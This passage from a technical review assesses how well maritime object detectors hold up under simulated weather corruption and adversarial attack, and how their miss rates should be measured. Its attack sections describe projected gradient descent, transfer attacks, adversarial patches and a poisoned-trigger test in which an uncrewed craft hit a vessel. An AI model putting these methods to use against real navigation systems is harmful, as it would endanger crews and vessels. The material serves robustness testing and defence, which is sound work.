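Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed marine test considered here. They started with 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, a collection that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 for testing image classifiers. They then added rain, droplets, sun glare, occlusion (a masked square on or beside the ship), five fixed pairs of corruptions such as rain with fog, and a random pair that differs from image to image. Each of the 25 corruptions has five levels of severity.

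They applied these corruptions to the test images of SeaShips, SMD and SSAVE, which are described in the first section. Their image totals work out to 700, 133 and 83 images per corruption, respectively. On SeaShips, they tested 13 networks from four families: five sizes of YOLOv8, three of SSD (an older one-pass detector), two of NanoDet-Plus (a very light one) and three of the transformer RT-DETR. On SMD and SSAVE, they tested only the YOLOv8 models. They trained each network on clean images with its default settings, repeated the training and testing five times, and averaged the results.

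The main measure is relative mAP50, or rmAP50. For a corruption *c* with *S* = 5 levels of severity *s*, it is

*rmAP50(c) = (1/S) · Σ mAP50(s, c) / mAP50(clean) × 100%*

A detector with an rmAP50 of 57% under some corruption keeps, on average over the five levels, 57% of its clean score. Very different patterns can produce that average. For example, a detector could keep 95, 85, 60, 30 and 15% of its clean score at the five levels, or 95, 95, 85, 8 and 2%. In the second case, the detector works well through the third level and then fails almost completely.

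The next table gives results on SeaShips for the smallest and largest YOLOv8 models and one network from each of the other families. All values are rmAP50 in per cent, except in the last two rows.

| | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8x | SSD-R50 | NanoDet-Plus-m | RT-DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 95.0 | 98.2 | 89.0 | 72.5 | 99.4 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 75.5 |
| Droplets on the lens | 98.3 | 99.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
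| Sun glare | 95.5 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
| Motion blur | 98.3 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Zoom blur | 62.3 | 66.3 | 53.2 | 77.8 | 51.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 76.1 | 83.7 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 87.1 |
| Snow | 59.3 | 74.9 | 61.3 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| Contrast change | 57.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 49.2 | 93.8 |
| Contrast with droplets | 40.5 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 25.9 | 67.9 |
| Frost with fog | 41.7 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 24.3 | 56.3 |
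| Average of all 25 | 79.1 | 85.4 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| Clean mAP50 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 95.9 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Frames per second | 153 | 56 | 137 | 180 | 33 |

A lower rmAP50 can reflect errors other than missed vessels. In the failures that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the detector sometimes misses a ship, but it also detects one ship as two, puts a box in the wrong place or names the wrong type of ship, and all of these errors lower mAP50. The team reports that misses are particularly common among smaller objects such as fishing boats.

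Bounding boxes also become less accurate before detection fails. Averaging over stricter IoU thresholds, from 0.5 up to 0.95, lowered YOLOv8n's average retention from 79.1% to 71.8% on SeaShips and from 71.3% to 59.6% on SMD.

### Fog without distance

The detectors seem to cope well with fog on SeaShips, where YOLOv8n keeps 95.0% of its clean score and RT-DETR-R50 keeps 99.4%. Wang and colleagues took this fog from ImageNet-C with its original settings. ImageNet-C was made for ordinary photographs without distance data, and the boxes in the three marine datasets don't include distances either, so the fog cannot thicken with range as the exponential law requires.

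For the hull in the earlier example, a uniform fog with *t* = 0.61 is correct at a quarter of a mile when visibility is 2 miles. At one mile, the same fog leaves the hull with 37 grey levels of contrast, where real haze would leave 8 or 9, so the test is far too easy for distant vessels. Making the fog strong enough for a distant vessel makes the test too hard for a near one.

The contrast test casts further doubt on the fog scores. Reducing a picture's contrast pulls every pixel towards a common grey, which is the same as applying the haze formula with a constant *t* and that grey in place of *A*. YOLOv8n keeps 95.0% under fog but only 57.0% under contrast change. NanoDet-Plus-m drops from 72.5% under fog to 49.2% under contrast change, and RT-DETR-R50 also does worse under contrast change, though by only a few points. The two corruptions probably differ in strength, and neither has a scale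 in metres. The 95.0% therefore does not show that YOLOv8n is safe in fog.

A navigator needs to know how far away the detector can still find a small boat when visibility is 2 miles. A percentage averaged over five levels of uniform fog does not give that distance. The images Feng and colleagues made are more useful for this, and a tester could get the answer from them by sorting the ships by distance before counting misses.

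### Two disturbances at once

On SeaShips, droplets alone lower YOLOv8n's score by less than two per cent. The model keeps 57.0% of its score under a loss of contrast alone, but only 40.5% when droplets are added. RT-DETR-R50 keeps 99.3% with droplets alone and 93.8% with a loss of contrast alone, but only 67.9% with both.

This is more than the two effects would cause if they acted independently. In that case, YOLOv8n should keep at least about 57.0% × 98.3% = 56.0%. It should keep slightly more, because both effects grow with severity, which makes the average of the products larger than the product of the averages. Frost with fog also does more damage than expected, leaving 41.7% against an expected minimum of 51.4%. Other pairs show no extra damage. Rain with fog gives 74.6%, almost exactly the product of the two separate values, and noise with low contrast gives 52.2%, above the product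 of 43.4%.

A combination can also cause a miss without any such extra damage. Suppose a ship's score is 1.0 above the detection threshold in log-odds. Droplets lower it by 0.6 and a loss of contrast lowers it by 0.7. The detector still finds the ship under either change alone, but together they lower the score by 1.3 and it misses the ship. Wang and colleagues show a picture of something like this. A YOLOv8 model finds a cargo ship with either droplets or contrast loss at severity 2, but misses it when both apply.

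Testing disturbances one at a time therefore cannot rule out such misses, and bad weather at sea seldom involves only one. Rain brings droplets and poor light, and spray comes with a pitching camera. The benchmark's 19 single corruptions form 171 pairs. Wang and colleagues test five of these pairs by name and sample the rest through a random-pair condition, under which YOLOv8n keeps 67.5% and YOLOv8x 75.7%. They always combine corruptions of equal severity, so the test never includes light haze with a badly wetted lens.

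### Different weak points

RT-DETR-R50 loses very little when contrast drops but keeps only 51.9% of its clean score under zoom blur, which smears the picture outwards from its centre. NanoDet-Plus-m shows almost the opposite pattern, keeping 49.2% under contrast change and 77.8% under zoom blur. Rain also changes the general ranking. SSD-R50, an older design with the lowest clean score in the table, keeps 90.9% in rain, while RT-DETR-R50 keeps 75.5%.

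These differences don't show in the averages. Over all 25 corruptions, RT-DETR-R50 keeps 84.6% and YOLOv8l, the second-largest YOLOv8, keeps 84.7%. Under contrast change, however, YOLOv8l keeps 65.6%, which is 28 points less than RT-DETR-R50. For a ferry on a misty estuary, that difference would probably matter more than the average.

The average also gives every corruption the same weight, so zoom blur counts as much as rain, even though a ship's own movement hardly ever causes it. At 20 knots, a ship moves about 20 centimetres during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. This enlarges a vessel 500 metres ahead by 0.04%, which shifts its image by less than half a pixel, even at the edge of a frame 1,920 pixels wide. Strong zoom blur would require someone to change the camera's zoom during the exposure, yet it accounts for RT-DETR-R50's worst single result. A more useful average would weight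 each condition by how often the ship encounters it.

The effect of a disturbance also depends on the waters and cameras. Snow leaves YOLOv8n with 59.3% on SeaShips, 44.9% on SMD and 75.7% on SSAVE. Noise hurts it most on SMD, and motion blur hurts it most on SSAVE, which has many small objects. In fog, however, it does better on SMD than on SSAVE, keeping 90.2% compared with 78.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the SMD training videos include real fog. Their explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it is right.

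Such comparisons warrant caution because the test sets are small. The team's reported uncertainties, mostly between one and two points for the averages, measure variation between training runs but not how much the results would change with another 83 pictures of Belgian waterways.

### Clean scores and model size

On clean SeaShips images, every YOLOv8, NanoDet-Plus and RT-DETR model scores between 98.8 and 99.8. Under corruption, the averages for the same models range from 72.4% to 85.4%. YOLOv8m and the larger NanoDet-Plus both score 99.2 on clean images, but their averages under corruption are 83.7% and 73.8%. When nearly all detectors do this well on clean images, those scores are of little use for judging how close each one is to failing.

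A relative measure such as rmAP50 can make a poor detector look robust, because a boat that the detector already misses in clear weather can't be lost when fog comes in. On clean images, YOLOv8n scores 98.5 on SMD and 79.9 on SSAVE. Under corruption, it keeps 71.3% of the first score and 74.6% of the second, so it seems more robust on SSAVE, although its average score is about 70 on SMD and 60 on SSAVE. Interpreting rmAP50 therefore also requires the clean score.

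A network's size predicts its robustness better than its score on clean images does. From YOLOv8n to YOLOv8x, the average rises from 71.3% to 81.7% on SMD, from 74.6% to 84.6% on SSAVE, and from 79.1% to 85.4% on SeaShips, where this cuts the loss by about 30%. Larger networks also do better on average within each of the other three families. *Navigating the Waters of Object Detection* (2024), an earlier study by much of the same team, found the same general tendency with 15 corruptions on three waterborne datasets.

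The large model, YOLOv8x, is slower than YOLOv8n, processing 56 frames per second rather than 153 on an Nvidia P100 graphics card. On that hardware, it would still easily keep up with one camera at ten frames per second. The difference matters more when a small boat has a weaker computer, or when several cameras share one computer. Wang and colleagues warn that speed comparisons between model families may be biased, because each family comes with its own software.

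Larger models are not more robust in every case. For YOLOv8 on SeaShips, resistance to Gaussian noise stops improving at the middle size, with 84.4% for YOLOv8m and 83.7% for YOLOv8x. A larger RT-DETR does no better in rain, where the smallest model keeps 76.1% and the largest 75.5%. But on SMD, size brings one of the study's largest gains in rain, from 63.4% for YOLOv8n to 92.3% for YOLOv8x. The study does not explain why larger networks are generally more robust. The gain from size is also small compared with the differences between conditions, since YOLOv8x still loses nearly half its score when droplets and low contrast occur together.

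### How large the changes are

The worst results in the benchmark come from large image changes. At the upper end of the severity scale, frost, snow or extreme loss of contrast obscures much of the ship for a person too. The 40.5% for YOLOv8n under droplets and low contrast is an average over the whole scale, so it does not measure how often the detector fails on a vessel that a watchkeeper would see at once.

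Several milder changes do almost no harm. On SeaShips, YOLOv8n keeps 99.4% of its score when brightness changes, 99.7% after JPEG compression and all of it after pixelation. Compression does more harm on the other two datasets, where YOLOv8n keeps about 96%. In the previous section, a change of one grey level could remove a detection, but that calculation used a boat whose confidence was already close to the threshold and a change in the most harmful direction. A typical SeaShips picture shows one large ship, whose confidence is probably far above any usual threshold.

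The average score over a test set can also stay steady while individual detections appear and disappear, as happened when Manfredi and Wang shifted images by one pixel. Wang and colleagues test still images, so their scores don't measure whether a detector loses and regains a boat between video frames.

Having people look for ships in the same corrupted images would help separate the detector's brittleness from a lack of information in the images. If people found 95% of the vessels at a given level of corruption and the detector found 60%, most of the detector's misses would be due to brittleness. If both found 60%, the images would lack the information needed to find the rest. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison in which networks lost accuracy faster than people as image quality fell, but that study tested naming objects rather than finding ships.

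### From simulated to real weather

Wang and colleagues argue that results on simulated corruptions carry over to real conditions. They cite two studies, one from 2021 on image classifiers and one from 2024 on detecting aircraft from other aircraft, and say that networks that improved on artificial corruptions also improved on real image changes. Neither study involved ships. Even if improvements do carry over at sea, that might justify choosing one detector over another, but it would not mean that a detector that keeps 95.0% of its performance in simulated fog also keeps 95.0% in real fog.

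They also offer marine evidence, but it does not fill the gap. They found that lower rmAP50 went together with missed ships, false alarms and misplaced boxes, and they describe this as a link to real-world failures. However, the failures they show come from the same simulated pictures as the scores. In their conclusion, they call for pictures with natural corruption and for studies of how well the simulated results transfer.

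Some real evidence comes from the yearly Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi), which runs competitions on marine images. Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026) report the latest round in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*. One competition used 1,203 test images from LaRS, a dataset of scenes from the viewpoint of an unmanned boat. The task was panoptic segmentation, in which the network assigns every pixel to a class and separates individual obstacles. This resembles detection, but the network returns outlines instead of boxes.

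PanSR, an existing marine method that the organisers ran for comparison, had the best overall score, 57.3 out of 100. The winning entry, M2F-DINOv3, scored 53.5. When the organisers sorted the pictures by condition, the order stayed the same in most groups, but M2F-DINOv3 overtook PanSR at night, under heavy reflections, in overexposed scenes, and in rain and fog. Kiefer and colleagues attribute this to the large and varied image collection used to train the first part of the winning network.

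A second competition allows a direct comparison of day and night. Its systems received colour, thermal and laser-scanner data, which gave them much more information than a camera alone. The table shows how well they outlined moving obstacles, measured by IoU in per cent.

| System | Day | Night | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' reference | 70.1 | 37.0 | 53% |
| GatedMemorySAM (first place) | 78.8 | 35.4 | 45% |
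| Adapted MFNet-SAM-LoRA (second) | 70.3 | 7.4 | 11% |
| Modified DustNet (third) | 60.7 | 13.5 | 22% |

The second-placed system nearly matched the organisers' reference by day but achieved a fifth of the reference's score at night. This agrees with the finding from simulations that good scores in easy conditions do not predict robustness. The night-time gap between the two systems is also much larger than any gap between systems in the SeaShips test averages.

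Darkness may not account for the whole decline, because the night pictures show different scenes from the day pictures, and entrants could see the correct answers for the day pictures but not for the night ones. A low IoU can also mean that a system found an obstacle but outlined it poorly. And because the systems combined several sensors, the scores do not measure how well a camera with an ordinary box detector would have done, though it is unlikely to have done better in the dark.

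Real images also contain smaller objects than the benchmark used for most of the simulated results. In the thermal images of a third MaCVi competition, recorded in German, British and Dutch waters for work on collision avoidance, 63.4% of the labelled objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and buoys and other navigational objects have a median size of about 8 by 19 pixels. On LaRS, too, the systems found the smallest obstacles least often. Haze, noise and motion blur all impair the detection of small objects more than large ones, so the high scores for fog, droplets and motion blur on SeaShips probably overstate how well a detector would work as a look-out at sea.

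A direct test of the simulations would be fairly simple to set up. A fixed camera on shore could film the same anchorage on clear and foggy days, next to an instrument that measures visibility. AIS messages would give the positions of many of the vessels, including some hidden from the camera by fog. The tester could then add simulated haze to the clear images, matching the visibility measured on the foggy days, and compare the misses at each distance with those in real fog. This would show whether the haze formula predicts the distance at which a detector starts to miss ships, although a camera on shore would not capture spray or the pitching of a deck.

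## Disturbances chosen to defeat the detector

In the earlier margin calculation, shifting every pixel value by one grey level in the most harmful direction was enough to make the detector miss a boat. Natural disturbances hardly ever change an image this way, but an attacker can search for that direction.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An attacker may want to hide a real object, invent one that is not there, or change an object's class. For a ship, hiding an object is the most direct route to a collision. An invented vessel can also cause harm if the ship stops or turns to avoid it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Securing our oceans* describes how researchers got a model trained to recognise a submarine to classify it as something unrelated. In that case, collision-avoidance software would still have a box to steer around, but it might apply the wrong traffic rule.

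A white-box attacker has the detector's design and learned weights, so they can compute how each pixel affects the result. A black-box attacker sees at most the detector's outputs. They can try many changes and keep those that lower the detector's confidence score, or they can build a substitute detector, attack that, and hope the same change works on the real one. Building a substitute is fairly easy because YOLO software and several marine datasets are public.

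An attacker's access matters at least as much as their knowledge of the detector. An attacker who can alter the frames between the camera and the detector can change any pixel. Without that access, they have to put an object in the scene, such as a printed pattern (an adversarial patch), which the camera records under whatever light and weather there is. An attacker can also tamper with the training images before the detector is deployed, which is known as poisoning.

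### Searching for the harmful change

For an attacker who can alter the frames, the task is to find a change *δ* to the image *x* that solves

*maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i*

*y* is the set of true boxes, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output differs more from them. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large, changing each pixel value by at most *ε*.

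The standard method for this search is projected gradient descent, which repeats one small step:

*xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))]*

The gradient *∇L* shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step *α*. The projection *Π* then pulls back any value that has moved more than *ε* from the original. (The formula climbs the loss. The name refers to the equivalent descent on a loss with the opposite sign.)

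In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) used ten steps of two grey levels each and limited the total change in each pixel to eight levels. If a pixel starts at 120 and every step pushes it upwards, it reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. Repeating the step helps because the gradient changes as the image changes, an effect the earlier margin calculation did not account for.

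That calculation still gives a rough estimate of the effect of an eight-grey-level change. For the boat with 2,400 input values and a gradient of 0.02 for each, the worst-case effect is 2,400 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.5 in log-odds, enough to lower a confidence score from 0.65 to just below 0.30.

Researchers often choose *ε* so that people won't notice the change, but a limit that suits a large ship in clear air can be too high for a distant one. In the haze example, a hull one mile away stood out from its background by only eight or nine grey levels. An attack with a limit of eight levels could brighten the hull until it almost matched the background. The vessel would then be nearly invisible in the image, so a miss would not show that the detector was brittle.

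### Hiding a vessel from a detector

A classifier gives one answer for a picture, so an attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class overtakes the right one. A detector has many candidate boxes, and several of them usually lie over the same vessel. To hide the vessel, the attacker must bring every one of them below the detection threshold *τ*:

*max s_b(x + δ) < τ, over all candidate boxes b on the vessel*

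where *s_b* is the score of box *b*.

Suppose a detector forms four overlapping boxes around a trawler, with scores of 0.81, 0.77, 0.58 and 0.36, and discards any box scoring below 0.30. Non-maximum suppression normally keeps only the first box. If an attack lowers only that box's score, to 0.20, the second box is no longer suppressed and the detector reports the trawler at 0.77. To hide the trawler, the attack has to lower all four scores below 0.30. In log-odds, the first must fall by about 2.3 and the fourth by only 0.3, so the highest-scoring box largely determines how hard the vessel is to hide.

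Changing a vessel's class is a different task, because the detector must still report a box but give it a new label. To make the detector report a vessel that isn't there, the attacker only has to push one of the many candidate boxes elsewhere in the image above the threshold. A high success rate at creating false vessels is therefore weak evidence that the same attacker could hide a real one.

### Attacks built on a substitute detector

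In the largest marine test of transfer, Manasut and colleagues trained six YOLO networks on each of seven combinations of three marine datasets, which gave 42 detectors. They used each detector to generate altered images and tested those images on all 42, including the detector that generated them, for a total of 1,764 attacks. The attacks came from a family called Targeted Objectness Gradient, which has versions for hiding, inventing and mislabelling objects, but they ran only the version that invents them. They also measured the percentage fall in mAP50 rather than the miss rate. Both choices limit what a navigator can learn from the test about missed vessels.

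As expected, attacks were generally strongest when the images were made with the target detector's own gradients. Transfer to other detectors varied widely, and a few detectors scored better on altered images than on the originals. Substitutes trained on all three datasets transferred better than those trained on one. When Manasut and colleagues excluded cases where the substitute and target shared training data, they found no significant difference between substitutes trained on one dataset and those trained on two. They suggest that extra data helps mainly because it makes the two detectors more likely to have learned from the same images. If so, developers who rely on well-known public datasets make their detectors easier to attack.

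The attacks did the most damage to detectors whose data included ABOships-PLUS, a dataset filmed from a sightseeing boat. It has the smallest objects of the three, and many of its ships blend into the background.

### A printed pattern at sea

A patch on a hull loses most of its detail when the camera sees it from far away. With the camera used in the earlier examples, a pattern one metre high is about 15 pixels high in the image at 100 metres and three pixels high at 500 metres. At 500 metres, its fine detail has averaged out into a few blocks of colour, and it may have little more effect on the detector than an ordinary painted panel.

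A flat pattern seen from 60 degrees to one side appears half as wide, and the curve of a hull distorts it further. This is less of an obstacle on a steady collision course, because the camera sees the other hull from nearly the same angle throughout the approach, and the pattern appears larger as the vessels get closer.

The light is harder to predict. A low sun brightens the pattern or leaves it in shadow, depending on whether the sun is behind the camera or the hull, and glare can saturate part of the sensor. Spray covers parts of the pattern, and rolling tilts it. Designers of such attacks therefore optimise the average effect over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. The pattern then no longer depends on one exact view, though it may be less effective in any particular view than a pattern made for that view alone.

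### The Plymouth tests

In an early study, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), Walter, Barrett and colleagues at the University of Plymouth tested such attacks on real uncrewed vessels. They report that several attacks worked, with consequences of varying severity, and that the effects at sea differed from those in simpler laboratory settings.

The team then turned this experience into a checklist for red teams, testers who play the attacker. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) sets out five stages: agree the scope, gather information about likely threats, try the attacks, report them with remedies, and test again after repairs. The team applied it to Bauza, an uncrewed Royal Navy test craft with a YOLOv8 detector. When Bauza loses contact with its operators, its software continues the mission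 if the detector reports nothing and stops to wait if it reports an object. Hiding an obstacle from the detector could therefore lead to a collision, and making it report an object that isn't there would hold the craft in place until contact returned.

The most dramatic result came from poisoning the training data so that the detector behaved normally until a particular printed pattern, the trigger, came into view. The testers ran the riskier trials on a smaller craft with the same software. When they physically displayed the trigger, the detector stopped recognising the vessel beside it, and the uncrewed craft hit that vessel. Larger triggers worked from farther away, and the position of the sun made a marked difference. Salt or water on the camera housing weakened both the attack and normal detection.

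This trial shows that a printed object can trigger a planted fault at sea, but the attacker must first gain access to the developer's data. It does not show that a patch can hide a vessel from an untampered detector. Walter and colleagues tested that only by adding a patch digitally to recorded images. In their example, rain, waves and difficult light had reduced the vessel's score to 0.57 before the patch made the detection disappear. They give no success rate over a set of images.

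In another digital test, small changes spread over the image lowered the detector's score for a boat from 0.82 to below the threshold of 0.3. Changing one pixel was less effective than published results on small, low-resolution pictures had suggested, and changing 50 pixels had limited success.

### Patches on hostile craft

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tests hiding more systematically, for shore cameras that must pick out uncrewed attack craft among ordinary boats in a port. Its dataset contains 25,262 images, including SeaShips and shore videos from the Singapore Maritime Dataset, but only 261 show the attack craft. Three detectors trained on it, two sizes of YOLO11 and one RT-DETR, found 91–96% of the undisguised attack craft in the test images.

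Reifschneider designed digital patches using the YOLO detectors but not RT-DETR, so that RT-DETR could stand in for an unknown system. The table shows how often a patch hid a craft that the detector had found without the patch, before any simulated bad weather was added.

| Attacker's knowledge | Detector under attack | Craft hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | YOLO11 small | 18% (6 of 33) |
| Full access | YOLO11 large | 23% (8 of 35) |
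| Detector family only | YOLO11, a different size from the substitute | 18–29% |
| No access | RT-DETR | 5–8% |

The samples are small. For 6 craft out of 33, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 34%. The attacker who knows only the family has the highest figure, probably by chance, since an attacker with full access should do at least as well. The drop on RT-DETR is more believable because it is larger and goes in the expected direction, but 5–8% is still only two or three craft.

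In 420 attempts, no patch made a detector label an attack craft as a harmless boat. A true success rate above about 1% would be unlikely if the attempts were independent, but they reuse the same few dozen pictures. Reifschneider contrasts this result with a road-vehicle study in which patches caused cars to be labelled as buses in over 90% of trials, and does not conclude that relabelling is impossible at sea.

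The study attacked only craft whose box was at least 32 pixels on its shorter side, so all the targets were fairly close or large. With the camera used in the earlier examples, a boat three metres high reaches that size at about 145 metres, or 14 seconds away at a closing speed of 20 knots. A longer lens extends the range. Still, a ship that has tracked a boat for several minutes is better off than one that encounters the patch with no earlier detections.

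### Misses that belong to the weather

Reifschneider also tested the patches under seven simulated viewing conditions, including glare, spray, motion blur and a rough sea, each at five levels of severity. At the higher levels, the conditions alone could cause the detector to miss a vessel. Counting all misses on patched images would therefore include some that the patch did not cause.

Suppose a detector finds the craft in 40 clear pictures. With heavy simulated spray and no patch, which is the unpatched control, it misses the craft in 12 of them. With the patch added to the same sprayed pictures, it misses 18, including the same 12. The raw rate is 18/40, or 45%. But the patch could have made a difference only in the 28 pictures where the detector found the craft in the control. It did so in 6 of those, or 21%.

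The rates in the table and the weather results below are corrected in this way. Glare and spray raised the rates by up to 22 percentage points at the worst setting, while a rough sea made little difference. Against RT-DETR, the highest rate in any condition was 16.7%. The corrected rates still include misses that occurred only with the patch and the spray together. As conditions worsen, the correction also leaves the more easily detected vessels in the sample, so rates at different severities are measured on somewhat different vessels.

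Spray appears to help this attack, whereas water on the camera weakened the one at Plymouth. This may be because the poisoned detector at Plymouth has to recognise its trigger, which water makes harder, while a hiding patch only has to further lower a score that the spray has already reduced.

A patch also covers part of the boat, and the unpatched control does not account for this. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, tested for this effect on overhead images of ships. Random patterns succeeded 7.1–10.5% of the time and optimised patches 49–58%. These rates transfer poorly to a camera at deck height, because an overhead camera sees the whole deck and outline from a nearly constant angle, with no horizon and no spray in front of the hull. But the comparison with random patterns is useful in any view. Reifschneider's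 5–8% on RT-DETR is no higher than the rate for random patterns on overhead images, so covering part of the boat might account for much of it.

### How likely an attack is

The digital attacks require access that would usually give an attacker easier options. Walter and colleagues point out that anyone able to change Bauza's camera frames during a mission could probably take over its computer more easily. Computing a new change for each frame would also be difficult, because at 60 frames per second the attacker would have about 17 milliseconds per frame. Manasut and colleagues describe changes prepared in advance to work on many images, which would avoid this time limit, but the attacker would still need access to the image stream.

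Walter and colleagues consider a physical patch one of the most likely attacks on Bauza, since it needs no access to the vessel and perhaps none to the detector. Reifschneider's results suggest a smaller threat, at least for the one patch method tested. A patch is an unreliable way to cause a collision if the attacker doesn't know the detector and most attempts fail even in a digital test. It might be more attractive against a fleet of identical vessels, because the attacker could try it many times.

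Reifschneider documents deception in real attacks at sea, but the attackers used physical disguise. Houthi forces in the Red Sea used fishing boats as camouflage, and some attack craft carried dummies that made them look crewed. A detector that labels such a craft a fishing boat has detected the vessel. A merchant ship's collision-avoidance software would still steer the ship clear of it, though a port's guards might let it come too close.

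A craft hidden from the camera may still show up on radar, and the mismatch can raise an alarm. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025), a later paper from Plymouth, builds on this idea by combining several sensors so that an attacker has to deceive more than one. A small crewless boat that relies on its camera alone lacks that protection.

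### Worst cases without an attacker

An engineer who expects no attacker can still use the search to measure how close a detector is to failing. If projected gradient descent hides a vessel with a change of two grey levels, the detector's worst-case margin for that vessel is at most two levels. Repeating the search with smaller and larger limits gives an upper bound on the margin for each vessel in a test set. Two detectors with the same clean mAP50 may have clearly different margins, and the engineer can inspect the vessels with the smallest margins one by one. Adversarial training aims to widen these margins by adding such altered images to the training data.

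A detector that fails when an attack changes the image by two levels may still survive much larger natural changes, so the figure is not a probability of failure. A failed search is also weak evidence that the detector is robust, because a better search might have found a harmful change. Only a mathematical guarantee can rule out every harmful change up to a given size.

Searching among disturbances that can really occur may be more useful for ordinary navigation. A tester could vary the haze density, the sun's height and the position of a few droplets, rather than each pixel separately, and look for the combination that lowers a vessel's score most. Wang and colleagues did something similar by hand when they placed simulated sun glare directly over each ship. An automated search would find bad combinations that a fixed list of test conditions leaves out, and the engineer could then ask how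 often the ship is likely to meet them.

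## Measuring how often vessels are missed

Most of the marine results so far are mAP50 scores or percentages of them. A ship's detector uses one detection threshold, but mAP50 does not depend on that threshold, so the score can stay high even when the detector misses every vessel at that threshold.

### A score that ignores the threshold

To compute average precision (AP) for one class of object, a tester sorts all the boxes from the test set by confidence score and works down the list. Precision at any point is the share of boxes so far that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects found so far. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the usual sum:

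*AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ*

*Rₙ* and *Pₙ* are recall and precision at step *n*, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. The formula uses the scores only to rank the boxes. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives an example with ten real objects and ten boxes, one of them false. AP is 0.81 if the false box has the highest score and 0.90 if it has the lowest. (Both figures include the customary smoothing, which replaces each precision value with the best one reached at that recall or higher.) Dividing all ten scores by ten would change neither result.

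Suppose a detector gives the vessels in a test set scores of about 0.6 in clear air, and haze lowers every score to about 0.25 without changing the order, so mAP50 stays the same. With a threshold of 0.30, however, the detector finds every vessel in clear air and none in haze. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives a similar example, in which two sets of boxes differ only in their scores and get the same AP.

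Real haze also changes the order of detections by score, because it weakens distant boats more than near ones, so mAP50 usually falls too. But the fall in mAP50 need not match the fall in recall at 0.30, and high-scoring false alarms can lower mAP50 even if the detector misses no additional boats. AP is still useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that it doesn't help choose one.

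### Recall at the working threshold

A navigator needs to know the detector's recall (the share of vessels it detects) at the confidence threshold the ship will use, along with the number of false alarms per image. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured both on road scenes with the detector YOLOv8x. They set a limit of 20% missed objects. The detector missed 25.1% in fog with a single threshold for all weather, and 28–36% at night with a threshold chosen on clear days.

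Choosing a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within the allowed limit. In fog, rain, snow and sand, this resulted in between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, on a different dataset, it resulted in between 43 and 117, which would make the detector useless on a ship's bridge. The recall target was the same in all these conditions, so recall alone would not have shown the difference.

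Taylor and colleagues propose to start from the price instead. Suppose one miss is as bad as *λ* false alarms, and a box has probability *p* of containing a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it costs *λp*. The detector should therefore keep the box if

*p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)*

If missing a vessel is as bad as 19 false alarms, the detector should keep every box with at least a 5% chance of containing a vessel. Raw confidence scores often aren't true probabilities, so a second model is used to estimate that chance.

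The miss rate also depends on how the tester averages. Taylor and colleagues compute the fraction of objects missed in each image and then average over images. If the detector misses the only boat in one image and finds all nine in another, the average miss rate per image is 50%, but the miss rate per boat is 10%. Either figure can be useful if the tester says which it is.

### Splitting the result by size, distance and class

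Overall recall mostly reflects how well a detector finds the most common type of vessel in the test set. Suppose a test has 900 large ships and 100 small boats, and the detector finds 98% of the ships and 40% of the boats. Overall recall is 92.2%. If haze then lowers recall for the boats to 10% and leaves recall for the ships unchanged, the detector misses three quarters of the boats it used to find, but overall recall falls by only three points, to 89.2%.

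An evaluation should break down miss rates separately by size in pixels and by distance in metres. A dinghy at 300 metres and a freighter at several kilometres may be equally tall in the image, but the ship carrying the camera has much less time to avoid the dinghy. Distance is harder to obtain because a photograph doesn't record it. AIS can supply it for vessels that carry a transmitter, and radar or a laser scanner can supply it for many of the others.

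Class matters for a similar reason. On roads, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that cars remained comparatively easy to detect in bad weather, while detection worsened most for buses, with trucks in between. Buses are larger than cars, so size alone does not predict which objects a detector will miss. A detector that reliably finds ferries in rain may therefore still miss barges.

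For a look-out, it also helps to count a vessel as found even if the detector gets the class wrong or places the box slightly off, and to report those errors separately. With strict matching, a small boat can be counted as missed because its box is one pixel off, as in the IoU example at the beginning.

### The same vessel, with and without the disturbance

Recall before and after a perturbation gives only the net change. Suppose a test set has 100 vessels and the detector finds 90 in the clean images and 78 in haze. It may have lost 12 and gained none, or lost 17 and gained 5 that it had missed before. Because the same vessels appear in both sets of images, a tester can follow each one and compute

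*loss rate = vessels found clean but missed when perturbed / vessels found clean*

In the second case, this is 17/90, or 19%, while recall has fallen by only 12 points. The difference is even larger for disturbances that help detection as often as they harm it, such as the one-pixel shifts that Manfredi and Wang tested.

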